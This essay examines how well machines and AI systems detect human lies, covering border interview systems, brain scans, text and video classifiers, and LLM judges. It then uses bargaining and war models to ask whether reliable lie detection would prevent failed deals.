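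*Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) describes how the detector works. Neural networks find the face and eyes in each video frame and record their state, for example whether the left eye is half closed. The system tracks 38 such measurements and summarizes them for every second of video. A final network scores each second between −1 for truthful and +1 for deceptive, and the average over an answer determines the verdict. The developers call these movements microgestures and distinguish them from microexpressions because the system needs no theory of what any movement means. It learns which combinations went with lies in its training examples. This avoids the problems with Ekman's theory, but nobody can say when the learned pattern should hold for a new kind of person or lie.

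The training examples came from 32 volunteers. Fifteen packed a suitcase with harmless items and answered 13 questions truthfully. The other 17 received a false identity and a forbidden item, such as soap powder standing in for drugs, and lied about both. In the first test the system was right about 96 percent of the time, but it had been trained on other seconds of the same people's interviews, so it could partly rely on what it had learned about each person. When the developers tested it on people who weren't in the training data, accuracy fell to 74 percent for liars and 76 percent for truth-tellers. These averages came from only 18 people, and accuracy varied widely among them. The system was right 100 percent of the time about some of them and 10 percent of the time about one liar.

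A reporter who tried the system at the border between Serbia and Hungary got a similar result. She answered all 16 questions honestly, and the system judged four of the answers false, according to The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019). With a false alarm rate of about 24 percent per answer, an honest traveler should expect about four false alarms in 16 answers. If the errors were independent, only about 1 percent of honest travelers would get through the interview without a false alarm. The reporter learned her result only because she filed a request under European privacy law.

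The public had trouble finding out how the system worked. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the EU's research agency for the project's documents in 2018 and sued when it released only some of them. In 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the agency had not examined his request properly. According to Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, the ruling opened up general discussion of the technology's reliability, ethics and legality but let the project's partners keep commercially sensitive information secret. He appealed and lost in 2023. *Breyer Case*, by the law firm DeBandt, explains that the EU's highest court accepted that the public had a genuine interest in such research but did not think it outweighed the companies' interests in this case.

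Breyer, who campaigns against the technology, says the released papers prove that everyone involved knew the detector would be illegal and unethical to use. The court did not rule on that question. For cooperation, the secrecy matters at least as much as the ethics, because two governments could hardly both rely on a detector if a company could refuse to show one of them how the detector produced its results.

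### Voices, skin temperature and eye movements

Voice stress analysis is supposed to work on a telephone call or a recording. Its sellers say that stress changes a faint tremor in the muscles of the voice box, at between 8 and 14 vibrations a second, and that software can detect the change. Keller-McNulty describes a good test of the idea. Researchers asked 319 jail inmates whether they had recently used any of five illegal drugs, then checked the answers with drug tests, which were a nearly perfect guide to who had lied. Of the two voice systems tested, one caught 20 percent of the liars and the other caught 8 percent. Only 17 percent of the first system's flags and 7 percent of the second's were right, and the rest were false alarms. If few inmates were lying, that would explain some of the false alarms, but not why the systems missed most of the lies.

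The JASON scientists conceded that such a system, like the polygraph, might still make people more truthful if they believed it worked. They added that a cardboard box covered in aluminum foil could do the same for far less money (Aftergood, 2021, *Quest for Truth*).

Thermal imaging uses a heat-sensitive camera, usually pointed at the skin around the eyes. The theory is that stress changes blood flow there and warms the skin. In one study, researchers claimed to classify 87 percent of people correctly. Keller-McNulty rechecked the numbers and found that before the researchers filtered their data, the method had been right about 22 of 39 people, or 56 percent. The filter changed the verdict on 14 people, and 13 of those changes were corrections. The researchers did not explain why the data needed this filter. Without an explanation or a test on new people, the higher figure is weak evidence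 of how well the method works.

Eye trackers measure where people look, for how long, and how wide their pupils are. Good evidence links these measurements to a person's interests and perhaps mental effort, but the JASON study found no validation of eye tracking as a lie detector. According to the Policing Project's *Five-Minute Biometrics Primers*, police forces in Utah, Texas, Ohio, Louisiana and Florida have nevertheless used an eye-tracking test called EyeDetect to vet recruits. Its maker, Converus, has also lobbied the US government to use it on refugees.

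JASON also looked at lasers and radar that measure heartbeat and breathing from a distance. These would appeal to an intelligence service because the target need not know about them. In 2008, though, it was unclear whether they could measure a heartbeat properly, let alone detect a lie. In the main test of the laser, volunteers lay still with reflectors stuck to their skin. The researchers reported that the laser agreed with an ordinary heart monitor, but they had used that monitor to find each beat in the laser signal, so the test did not show that the laser could detect heartbeats on its own.

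Cameras and software have improved enormously in the 18 years since the JASON study, but better sensors solve only part of the problem. Even a camera that measures a pulse perfectly from across a room can't reliably identify a liar by it, because an honest person's pulse can race too. Newer AI systems are designed to get around this by combining video, sound and the speaker's words.

### How brain scans detect lies

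The main scanning method is functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI. Active parts of the brain receive more oxygen-rich blood, which has slightly different magnetic properties from oxygen-poor blood, and the scanner maps the difference every few seconds. A single image does not show a lie, so researchers have to subtract the scans taken in one condition, such as telling the truth, from those taken in another, such as lying.

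In a well-known early experiment, a volunteer received a playing card and earned money by denying that he had it. In the scanner, he saw his own card and others, and answered "no" each time. Subtracting the brain activity during the true answers from the activity during the false ones isolates lying only if the two conditions differ in no other way. But the volunteer also recognized his own card, and it mattered more to him than the rest, so the difference on the scan could come from recognition or attention. Lying tends to increase activity in areas toward the front of the brain, but so do many other tasks that require effort.

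The first brain-scan studies could detect lying only by averaging over a group. By 2005 several teams could tell lies from truth in individual volunteers more than 75 percent of the time, and some later reports reached 80 to 90 percent. The polygraph is about as accurate in the laboratory. Two companies, Cephos and No Lie MRI, licensed the technology from universities and began selling scans.

A negotiator could not use a brain scan to check a single remark in a meeting. The person has to lie still in a large magnet, and the signal is so noisy that researchers repeat each type of question up to a dozen times, in random order. People can also disrupt the test. When Giorgio Ganis and colleagues taught volunteers to make tiny hidden finger and toe movements at particular moments, the accuracy of one scan-based test fell from 100 percent to 33 percent.

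### Brain scans in court

Cephos tried to get its scans admitted as evidence in an American court in *United States v. Semrau*. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist in Tennessee, was on trial for defrauding government health insurance programs, and he wanted the jury to hear that scans showed he had not meant to cheat. Cephos had scanned him while he answered questions about two kinds of billing. The results indicated that he was truthful about the first and deceptive about the second. The company's head blamed fatigue, scanned him again on the second topic, and reported that he was truthful. The company's head also conceded that the scans could show only whether Semrau was truthful overall, not whether he had told the truth on any particular question.

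The trial court excluded the scans in 2010, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2012. The judges noted that nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory and that scientists had not generally accepted it. The prosecution also had not known about the scans beforehand. New Mexico's disclosure rule for polygraphs is meant to guard against this kind of private retesting.

### Why lies told on instruction are different

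The judges' doubt about real-world accuracy concerns the central weakness of this research. In most scanning experiments, the researcher tells the volunteer when to lie and already knows the truth. The false answer is barely a lie, since nobody is meant to believe it. The volunteer does not decide whether to lie, has no reason to feel guilty and loses at most a small payment if the scan exposes him. He also has not spent months rehearsing a story, as an official hiding a weapons program might have. Any of these differences could change brain activity.

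Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton studied something closer to real lying in 2009. Their volunteers predicted coin flips in a scanner and won money for correct predictions. On some flips they only had to say afterwards whether they had been right, so they could cheat. Some clearly did, since they claimed far more correct guesses than luck would allow. The cheaters showed extra activity in brain areas linked to self-control both when they cheated and when they passed up a chance to. Volunteers who stayed honest showed no such increase. If this holds more widely, a scan might help identify who is tempted to lie, but it would have trouble picking out which of their statements are lies. Greene and Paxton also inferred the cheating from improbable luck, so they did not know for certain that any single answer was false.

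Better evidence would require trials on people who chose to lie for their own reasons, with an independent way of knowing who had lied. The samples would have to be large enough to measure both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Such trials are difficult because people with serious secrets seldom volunteer the truth afterwards. Economists have used brain scanners for an easier task, estimating how much a person values something that a group might buy together.

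### Brainwaves and recognition

A cheaper brain test is used to check whether a person recognizes something. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a change in voltage, called the P300, roughly 300 milliseconds or more after a person notices something rare and meaningful. In 1988, J. Peter Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed using it to detect concealed knowledge. The procedure follows the concealed information test but uses the P300 instead of the polygraph's measurements.

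This test avoids some of the problems with scans. The equipment is portable, the timing is precise, and the test does not depend on finding a pattern of brain activity unique to lying. In the laboratory it does at least as well as the polygraph's skin and breathing measurements. But people can learn to interfere with it by giving the irrelevant items some private meaning. Like the older version, it also works only when the questioner already knows the secret detail. Even when an official recognizes the name of a hidden site, inspectors cannot tell from the test whether he learned it by working there or by reading an intelligence report.

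## How well do AI systems detect human lies?

AI systems that analyze only a person's words are right about 74 percent of the time in published tests, compared with 54 percent for unaided people. Many of those tests used easy material, such as fake hotel reviews, and accuracy drops on new kinds of lies. Systems that also use video and audio of the speaker have mostly been less accurate. Text would be the most convenient thing to test in a negotiation, because a letter or transcript is enough and nobody has to wear a sensor.

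### How a text-based detector works

Researchers first collect statements and label each one honest or deceptive. They might ask 200 people to describe their last holiday and another 200 to invent one. Software then turns each statement into a list of numbers. The simplest programs count certain types of words, such as "I" and "me" or words for negative emotions. Newer ones use a neural network to produce embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

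Next, a program searches for a rule that predicts the labels from the numbers. A simple rule multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the statement as a lie if the total passes a threshold. The researchers then test the rule on statements that they did not use to find it.

The difficulty of this test depends on where the new statements come from. If the researchers hold back 40 of the 400 holiday stories, those 40 will have the same topic, instructions and kind of writer as the rest, and a detector can score well by picking up quirks of that one collection. A test on a separate collection is harder and closer to real use.

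Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, can judge whether a statement is a lie without being trained specifically for that task. A user prompts the model by describing the task, perhaps adding a few labeled examples, and asking for a verdict. Researchers can also fine-tune a language model by training it further on labeled statements.

### What 25 years of tests found

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) covers 289 reports describing 6,136 of these detectors and pools results for the 3,653 with enough reported detail. Their average accuracy was 74.4 percent, plus or minus about three points, on an even mix of lies and truths. Under the standard statistical model, that corresponds to an accuracy index of about 0.82, compared with 0.56 for unaided people and 0.86 for the polygraph in the laboratory.

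The average comes from a narrow range of lies. About 42 percent of the reports dealt with fake reviews, and 82 percent used only English. A quarter of them used the same collections of hotel reviews, with honest reviews from TripAdvisor and fakes written by paid online workers. A detector can do well on these collections by distinguishing travelers from paid workers, even if it has learned nothing about lying.

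AI systems were less accurate at judging statements that people made in person. After adjusting for other differences between the studies, Loconte and colleagues estimated an accuracy of 62 percent for experiments conducted offline and 80.5 percent for those conducted online. They suggest that accuracy is higher in online studies because these can collect more training examples. The offline estimate is uncertain, with a range of 45 to 76 percent, but offline experiments most resemble a conversation between negotiators.

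Accuracy also fell by an average of 4.7 points when researchers tested detectors on a different dataset, which they did for only 24 percent of them. But in some studies, detectors trained on false opinions did no better than chance on false statements about people's intentions. Cues that worked in one language have also failed in another. Nobody has a large collection of verified lies by diplomats, so a detector used on diplomats would have to learn from other people's lies.

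Researchers could fully verify who had lied in only 36 of the 289 reports (12 percent), for instance because they knew what was in a video that people were describing. In another 110, they told people to lie or be honest but could not check whether people complied. In 75 more, they inferred who had lied from evidence such as a judge's decision or human raters' impressions. Training a detector on raters' impressions is especially unpromising because the detector learns to reproduce the judgments of people who are wrong nearly half the time.

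Like other detectors, these programs do badly when lies are rare. When 90 percent of the statements in a collection are of one kind, either lies or truths, the programs' estimated accuracy is 83.6 percent, lower than the 90 percent they would get by always giving the more common answer. If one statement in a hundred is a lie, and a detector correctly classifies 74.4 percent of both lies and truths, only about 3 percent of the statements it flags as lies will be lies.

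### Is there a ceiling at 75 percent?

Loconte and colleagues argue that the accuracy of detecting lies from words has reached a ceiling of 70 to 75 percent. Their main evidence is that quite different methods reach similar accuracy. Trained people who score statements by hand for features such as sensory detail reach about 70 percent, and interviews designed to make lying mentally harder reach 71 percent. More sophisticated software has added little accuracy. Embeddings beat simple word counts by 1.5 percentage points. Transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, beat older statistical methods by 3.5 points, but large language models did 1.2 points worse than the older methods.

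The 74.4 percent figure, though, is an average over thousands of detectors of very uneven quality, so it doesn't establish an upper limit on accuracy. To show such a limit, researchers would need to find that the best detectors stop improving even with good data.

Some detectors score much higher. Samaradiwakara, de Silva and Lobb (2026), in *Semantics of Subterfuge*, compared 13 language models on seven datasets, using a score similar to accuracy. The best fine-tuned models reached 100 percent on book reviews and 92.5 percent on hotel reviews, but only 72 percent on testimony from Italian courts. The perfect score came from only about 24 test reviews, and the researchers attributed it partly to flaws in the dataset. These results don't refute the ceiling, but they show how much a score depends on the material.

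The statements themselves may limit accuracy. If honest and deceptive statements are often alike, even a perfect reader will confuse many of them, and the small gains from better software suggest that this is part of the explanation. But a questioner can make lies easier to detect. In the interview research, accuracy was 56 percent with standard questions and 71 percent with questions that made lying harder. A fixed limit is therefore more plausible for existing statements than for conversations in which the detector's user can ask more questions.

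Wrong labels could also limit a detector's measured accuracy. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, a perfect detector would appear to be right only 80 percent of the time. Estimated accuracy was 5.2 points lower when researchers had inferred who lied from something like a court decision than when they could verify it, as one would expect if some labels were wrong. But it was 5.7 points higher when they had instructed people to lie and could not check whether they did. More reliable labels might therefore lower the headline figure as easily as raise it. These adjustments are rough. For the least reliable labels, the same analysis gives an accuracy of 12.8 percent, far below guessing, and Loconte and colleagues warn that it could not separate the effect of the labels from that of the data source.

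The case against large language models is the weakest part of the argument. It rests on 12 reports, in which researchers mostly prompted the models without training them for the task, and training matters a great deal. On the hotel reviews, Samaradiwakara and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 60 percent with no examples and 72 percent with four, while a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 92.5 percent. All seven large language models they tested date from 2024, and AI has improved greatly since then, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the best current models could do after proper training.

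The evidence suggests a limit to how accurately a person or machine can tell whether a stranger's short statement is a lie. It does not establish that the limit is 75 percent accuracy, or that it would apply to longer conversations or to people the detector knows well.

### AI models as judges

Many people will ask a general-purpose AI model whether someone is lying without first training it to detect lies. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that researchers at Michigan State University and the University of Oklahoma tested such models in 12 experiments with more than 19,000 AI judges. Each judge received a recording of a person, either audio or video with sound, decided whether that person was lying and explained why. The researchers varied the background information, the share of lies and the personality the AI was told to adopt.

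In one experiment, AI judges correctly identified 85.8 percent of lies but only 19.5 percent of truths. They caught most of the lies because they called most statements lies, including about four out of five honest ones. On an even mix of lies and truths, their accuracy would be just under 53 percent. If one person in a hundred were lying, a flag from these judges would raise the chance that the flagged person was lying only from 1 percent to about 1.1 percent. A negotiator who relied on them would distrust most honest people and learn very little about who was lying.

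In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025), the AI judges' bias changed with the setting. When people talked about their friends, the judges leaned toward believing them, as humans do. They were also most accurate in this setting, at 57.7 percent. All 19,000 judges were the same model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, playing different characters. The experiments are therefore good evidence about one small model from 2024, but much weaker evidence about AI in general.

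Other models have erred in the opposite direction, judging too many statements true. Markowitz and Hancock, in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, found that language models called between 67 and 99 percent of statements true, compared with 59 to 64 percent for people. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) offers little hope that models that reason before answering will fix the problem. They were less inclined than other models to judge statements true, but still more inclined than people, and several advanced models recognized truths well and lies poorly.

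Asking a model to explain its reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Samaradiwakara and colleagues gave GPT-4o transcripts from American trials along with four labeled examples. It scored 85 percent when it answered directly and 63 percent when it reasoned step by step first. That test used only about 13 transcripts, and the score for direct answers fell to 78 percent when they repeated it on the whole dataset. The trials were public, so GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the verdicts.

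Because these biases change so easily, anyone using an AI model to detect lies would need to measure its hit rate and false alarm rate on the kind of statement it will judge, and measure them again whenever the model or its instructions changed.

### Adding video and sound

Letting a system see and hear the speaker, rather than only read a transcript, often hasn't made it better at detecting lies. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) trained several detectors on 320 laboratory videos of people describing someone they liked or disliked, either honestly or falsely. One detector scored 64 percent using only the words and 60 percent using words, sound and video together. Ready-made AI models that analyzed the video or sound without further training scored about 50 percent.

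The same type of detector reached 82 percent accuracy from video alone on 121 clips from real trials. But in that dataset, statements by people found guilty count as lies, and statements by people acquitted or exonerated count as true. A wrongly convicted defendant who told the truth would count as a liar. The detector may also have learned what defendants look like when a jury is likely to convict them. On the laboratory videos, where the researchers had told people when to lie, its accuracy from video was 54 percent.

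Researchers have recently begun to test these systems on datasets that weren't used to train them. In *DeceptionX*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a system that describes a video's images and sound, reasons about them and then gives a verdict. They trained it to detect microexpressions, shifts in gaze and tremors in the voice. The table compares its accuracy on three sets of videos with that of Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model Google released in November 2025.

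| Test videos | DeceptionX, trained on the same dataset | DeceptionX, trained only on the other two | Gemini 3 Pro, no special training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game shows | 70.1% | 58.4% | 62.1% |
| Laboratory recordings (Bag-of-Lies) | 61.4% | 56.3% | 53.4% |
| Laboratory recordings (MU3D) | 60.6% | 56.4% | 51.9% |

The system's average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets was 57 percent, only three points above unaided people. That figure slightly overstates its ability, because about 54 percent of the game-show clips are lies, so always answering "lie" would do almost as well on them.

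Zhang and colleagues present the system's written reasoning as an advantage for investigators, who need more than a verdict. The evidence the system cited matched reference descriptions of the videos well, scoring about 79 percent on the MU3D recordings, but only 61 percent of its verdicts on those recordings were right. The system could therefore describe a nervous glance correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. A detailed explanation may also lead people to trust the verdict more than they should.

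Public competitions have produced similar figures. *SVC 2025* (2025) describes a contest that tested detectors across several datasets, because earlier work had mostly tuned detectors for a single dataset. One entry, which *Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (2025) describes as the state of the art, was right 63 percent of the time in the first stage and 60 percent in the second. *SVC 2026* (2026), which covers the same organizers' contest the following year, still lists moving detectors from the laboratory to the real world as a key unsolved problem.

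### The Pentagon's AI polygraph

The US government hopes AI can improve the polygraph. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs background checks on federal employees, has asked Congress for $30.3 million over five years for a program called Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next. *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the money would pay for machine-learning software to score tests and for "standoff sensing," which takes readings from a person's body without attaching anything to it. The agency wants to use the results to vet staff and look for insider threats. Congress had not approved the request when the plan became public in September 2026.

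The agency has worked on alternatives to the polygraph for several years and has studied EyeDetect, an eye-tracking test that some police forces use on recruits. Trials at the Defense Intelligence Agency had mixed results by 2022, but the agency then commissioned a national laboratory to write a scoring algorithm that the government would own, according to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization*. In 2023 another Pentagon office chose two companies to build prototypes. One says it can measure heart and breathing rates with an ordinary camera, and the other tracks head movements, skin temperature and the activity of pores on the face.

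Declassified slides show that, as of July 2026, the Pentagon was also preparing AI tools to judge trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. When a reporter asked about criticism of these plans, the agency said on September 30 that its current polygraph research did not involve generative AI, large language models, facial movement coding, microexpressions or voice analysis. It added that it would keep watching those technologies in case they became useful. Sternstein (2026) points out in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* that the statement did not cover the slides' other models, which were meant to find patterns of "deceptive speech."

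The exclusions rule out some of the methods with the weakest evidence. They still allow the program in the budget, because software can score heart rate and sweat without analyzing a face or using a language model.

Experts who spoke to MIT Technology Review doubted the idea. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes the magazine's article, quotes the psychologist Sophie van der Zee as saying, "if you know how it works, you can beat it." The law professor Marion Oswald feared that the new tools would serve more as a psychological prop than as science. The agency might still find such a prop useful, because examiners value the polygraph for the admissions it produces.

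AI could make polygraph scoring more consistent, because a program would always score the same chart the same way. Making scoring more accurate is harder, because the government gives tens of thousands of polygraph tests a year but seldom learns who lied. The cases it does resolve often depend on confessions from people who failed, so a program trained on those cases would learn to agree with past examiners, including in many of their mistakes.

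### What could raise accuracy

Better field data would help most with the problem of ground truth. Loconte and colleagues propose combining existing datasets into one large multilingual collection and using it to train a general model of deception, which researchers could adapt to particular tasks. This might reduce the drop in accuracy on new kinds of lies. But merging datasets does not correct their labels, so the collection would also need real statements that somebody could later check, for example against bank records or documents from a lawsuit. Even then, the collection would contain mainly lies that people had discovered, so it would leave out the best liars.

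A detector might also do better if it had a long record of the speaker's verified truths and lies. People differ greatly in how they talk, so such a record could reveal changes that would mean nothing in a stranger. The border system iBorderCtrl did best on people in its training data, but each of them had either lied throughout or told the truth throughout, so it could succeed just by recognizing the person. A fair test would need both truths and lies from each speaker. A leader who has given hundreds of speeches might provide enough material, but a new negotiator would not. Speakers who knew about the detector could also change how they talk.

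The most promising approach may be to check what people say against other evidence. An AI system could compare a company's claims with its accounts, or an official's description of a site with satellite images. Current AI systems are much better at searching large numbers of documents than at interpreting a nervous glance. But this kind of fact-checking tests whether a statement is true, not whether the speaker believes it. It would flag an honest mistake and miss a lie that happened to be true, like the prisoner's in Sartre's story.

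Often the other side needs only the facts. A buyer who wants to know whether a roof leaks can send an inspector and ignore what the seller believes. But no public record shows the lowest price the seller would accept, or how long a government would really keep fighting. Unless the seller or the government has written the answer down, a fact-checker has nothing to compare their claims with.

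## Would reliable lie detection stop bargains from breaking down?

A reliable lie detector would save many bargains that fail because each side hides the worst terms it would accept, but not those that fail because one side will later gain by breaking the deal. It would also change who gets what, since people often get better terms when the other side does not know their limit. The same logic applies to selling a piano and to avoiding a war.

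### Why good sales fall through

Suppose a woman would sell her piano for $400 or more, and a man would pay up to $600 for it. A sale at any price in between would leave both better off, and they would share a gain of $200. But neither knows the other's limit, and if both lie about their own to get a better price, there may be no sale.

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no way of bargaining can fully solve this problem. Their theorem concerns one seller and one buyer of a single object. Each person knows only their own value for it, which is the lowest price the seller would accept or the highest the buyer would pay. The values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a range that overlaps the other's. Under these conditions, some worthwhile sales must fail unless an outsider adds money or one of the traders can expect to lose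 by taking part.

The theorem covers every possible procedure, including haggling, sealed offers and mediation. The proof relies on a shortcut called the revelation principle. For any procedure, we can imagine a mediator who asks both people for their true values and then makes the moves each would have made with the value they report. If those moves were already the best they could do, neither gains by lying to the mediator. The proof therefore only needs to consider procedures in which honesty is each person's best choice, and work out what it takes to make it so.

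Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate this cost for a case in which the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Here, 1 stands for $1,000. If every worthwhile sale went through, the average gain would be 1/6, or $167, counting zero when the seller values the piano more than the buyer does. But for honesty to be in both sides' interest, the buyer and seller would each have to gain $167 on average. That is twice the gain available, so an outsider would have to contribute another $167.

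Without a subsidy, people hold out for better prices and lose some sales. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a procedure in which the buyer and seller submit sealed offers. If the buyer's offer is higher, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise the seller keeps the object. Write *c* for the seller's value and *v* for the buyer's. In one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither person can improve on alone, the offers are:

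**seller asks (2/3)c + 1/4, buyer offers (2/3)v + 1/12**

The buyer could make a few more deals by offering more, but he would then pay more in every deal he would have made anyway. At this offer, the two effects balance. The woman, who would accept as little as $400, asks for $517, and the man, who would pay as much as $600, offers $483. They therefore make no deal and lose the $200 they could have gained between them.

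The buyer's offer reaches the seller's only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. Write *g* for the gap between the two values. Small gaps are more common than large ones, and the probability density of a positive gap is 1 − *g*. The average gain is therefore:

**∫ g(1 − g) dg from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64**

That is $141 of the possible $167, or about 84 percent. The people in this example lose 44 percent of worthwhile sales, but these are the less valuable ones. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure without a subsidy would produce a larger average gain.

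The theorem does not cover every bargain. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's can only be 0 or 3, they can agree to trade at a price of 2 whenever both are willing, and they will never miss a worthwhile sale. The theorem also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however much money they have. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped this assumption and found that efficient trade is then sometimes possible.

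### What honest answers would change

Now suppose both people state their limits, a perfect detector confirms that they are telling the truth, and they trade at the price halfway between those limits whenever the buyer's is higher than the seller's. Every worthwhile sale goes through, and the average gain rises to 1/6. Nobody has to pay people to be honest, because the detector would catch any lie.

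Buyers and sellers as groups both gain when everyone is honest, but the keenest traders (buyers with limits above about $850 and sellers with limits below about $150) do worse on average. For example, a buyer willing to pay the full $1,000 can expect to gain $281 with sealed offers, because he conceals how much he wants the piano, but only $250 with honest answers.

The effect is harsher if only one side can use the detector. Suppose the seller names a price and the buyer takes it or leaves it. Without a detector, her best price is halfway between her value and $1,000. If a detector reveals the most he would pay, she asks for almost exactly that.

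| Procedure | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed offers, no detector | $70 | $70 | $141 |
| Both tell the truth and split the difference | $83 | $83 | $167 |
| Seller names a price, no detector | $42 | $83 | $125 |
| Seller names a price after testing the buyer | $0 | $167 | $167 |

With either use of the detector, every worthwhile sale goes through, but in the last row the seller takes the whole gain. A sensible buyer would therefore agree to a test only if the seller had first accepted a rule for setting the price. In a sale, they could write that rule into a contract.

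### Talk that nobody can check

Most negotiators have no lie detector and must rely on what economists call cheap talk, which is claims that anyone can make freely and nobody can check. Cheap talk can still convey some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed person who advises someone else on a decision that affects them both. In the model, the adviser can credibly reveal only a range in which the truth lies, but can reveal more when the two people's interests are closer.

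For example, suppose a department needs a budget somewhere between 0 and 100, with every figure equally likely. Its head knows the figure and always wants 10 more than the department needs, while the finance director wants to give it exactly what it needs. The director can't trust a precise number, because the head would add 10 to it. But she can trust him to say whether the need is above or below 30. If he says "below," she gives him 15, the middle of that range, and if he says "above," she gives him 65. A head who needs 20 wants 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so he tells the truth. If he always wanted 25 more than the department needed, she couldn't trust even this rough answer.

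In bargaining over a price, one person's gain is the other's loss, so talk conveys much less. Every seller wants the buyer to believe that the lowest price she would accept is high, so the buyer learns nothing from her saying so. Talk may still help in small ways, such as by showing that someone is serious about negotiating, as Fearon notes.

### When a detector catches only some lies

Several economists have added an imperfect detector to these models. *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) describes two earlier results. Ivan Balbuzanov found that a speaker can reveal everything if the two sides' interests are close enough and the chance of catching a lie is neither very low nor very high. Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas studied speakers who always want to seem as good as possible, such as job applicants. Under some assumptions about what listeners believe, good and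 middling applicants tell the truth and only the worst lie, by claiming to be among the best. A middling applicant does not exaggerate, because an employer who caught her would take her for one of the worst.

In Sadakane and Tam's own model, the listener pays for each test. In the equilibrium that is best for the listener, speakers with the best news make precise claims, speakers with the worst news falsely make the same claims, and the listener tests those claims at random. Speakers in the middle say something vague but true, and the listener doesn't test them. What the listener learns from the tests is worth only what they cost, so the whole benefit of testing comes from speakers who stay honest because they might be tested.

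In this model, lie detectors also deter lies better than fact-checkers do. A fact-checker reveals the full truth, so the listener treats a caught liar exactly like someone who had admitted it, and the liar loses nothing by trying. A lie detector reveals only that the claim was false, and the listener then assumes the truth is something bad. But if a court could fine the liar, a fact-checker would deter lies too.

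*Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) is less encouraging. In its main example, politicians want every proposed war and voters want only the good ones. The politicians decide in advance how often to lie, and the voters know this policy. Suppose one proposed war in three is good, and voters support a war if it is at least 50 percent likely to be good. Without a detector, the politicians do best to praise every good war and half of the bad ones. Half of the wars they praise are then good, which is just enough for the voters to support every war the politicians praise.

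If a detector catches a quarter of the lies, the politicians respond by praising two thirds of the bad wars instead of half, so they get the same number of bad wars past the voters as before. In this example, a detector helps voters only if it catches more than half of all lies. A small false alarm rate hurts the politicians without helping the voters.

Even a perfect detector doesn't help voters in this model if politicians can be vague. Politicians can say "this war may be good or bad" about all the good wars and half of the bad ones, and admit that the rest are bad, without ever lying. To prevent this, voters would have to insist on a yes or no answer to whether a war is good. Even that may not be enough if a war can have three or more outcomes, because catching a false claim then rules out only one of them.

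Better detection can also hurt the listener, because it does not always produce better information. Min and Ederer consider politicians who can't always stick to their announced policy. If the policy binds them only a third of the time, voters gain a little as the share of lies caught rises toward 25 percent, then lose all of that gain once it passes 25 percent. When detection is weak, nobody believes these politicians when they praise a war, so they call good wars bad and hope that the detector will expose the lie. It is hard to imagine politicians doing this outside a model.

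Which of these models fits a negotiation depends mainly on whether the speaker can commit to a policy about lying. A press office with a long public record might come close, but a piano seller who meets a buyer once can't, so the more hopeful findings of Dziuda and Salas probably fit her better. In these models, liars who are caught lose only the listener's belief, and further penalties would make most people lie less.

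But penalties for lying can also leave listeners knowing less. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) studies speakers whose language can't fully express what they know. A graduate's grades, for example, reflect both her ability and some luck. If she faces a heavy penalty for misstating her record, she reports the grades as they are, luck included. If the penalty is lighter and she has some reason not to mislead the employer, she exaggerates but also partly corrects for the luck. An employer who expects the exaggeration can subtract it and learn more about her ability. A strict lie detector could discourage such useful exaggerations.

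### Why states fight when both could do better

War resembles a failed sale because fighting destroys things that the two sides could have shared. Fearon models this as a dispute over a territory worth 1. Suppose country A would win a war against country B with probability *p*, and war would cost them *c*A and *c*B. A should then accept any share above *p* − *c*A, and B should accept any division that gives A less than *p* + *c*B. Since both costs are positive, some divisions are always better for both countries than war. For example, if each country has an even chance of winning $100 and fighting costs each $20, war is worth $30 to each, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

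Besides private information and the commitment problem, Fearon considers a third reason rational governments might fight, which is that they may want something that cannot be divided, such as a throne claimed by two princes. He finds this less convincing because governments can usually add money or concessions on other issues. Lotteries can also settle such disputes, and Mafia families have used them to allocate construction contracts. Lie detection could not make an indivisible issue divisible, but it could reveal whether a government that calls an issue indivisible would in fact accept money for it.

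### A war that an honest answer would prevent

Adding numbers to this model shows how secrecy leads to war. The territory is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.1. A has a 60 percent chance of winning if its army is strong and a 30 percent chance if it is weak. A knows which it is, but B doesn't. B offers A a share of the territory, and A either accepts or fights.

Fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to a strong A and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to a weak one. B therefore has two sensible offers:

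- B can offer 0.5, which A accepts whether it is strong or weak. B keeps 0.5.
- B can offer 0.2. A weak A accepts, and B keeps 0.8. A strong A fights, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

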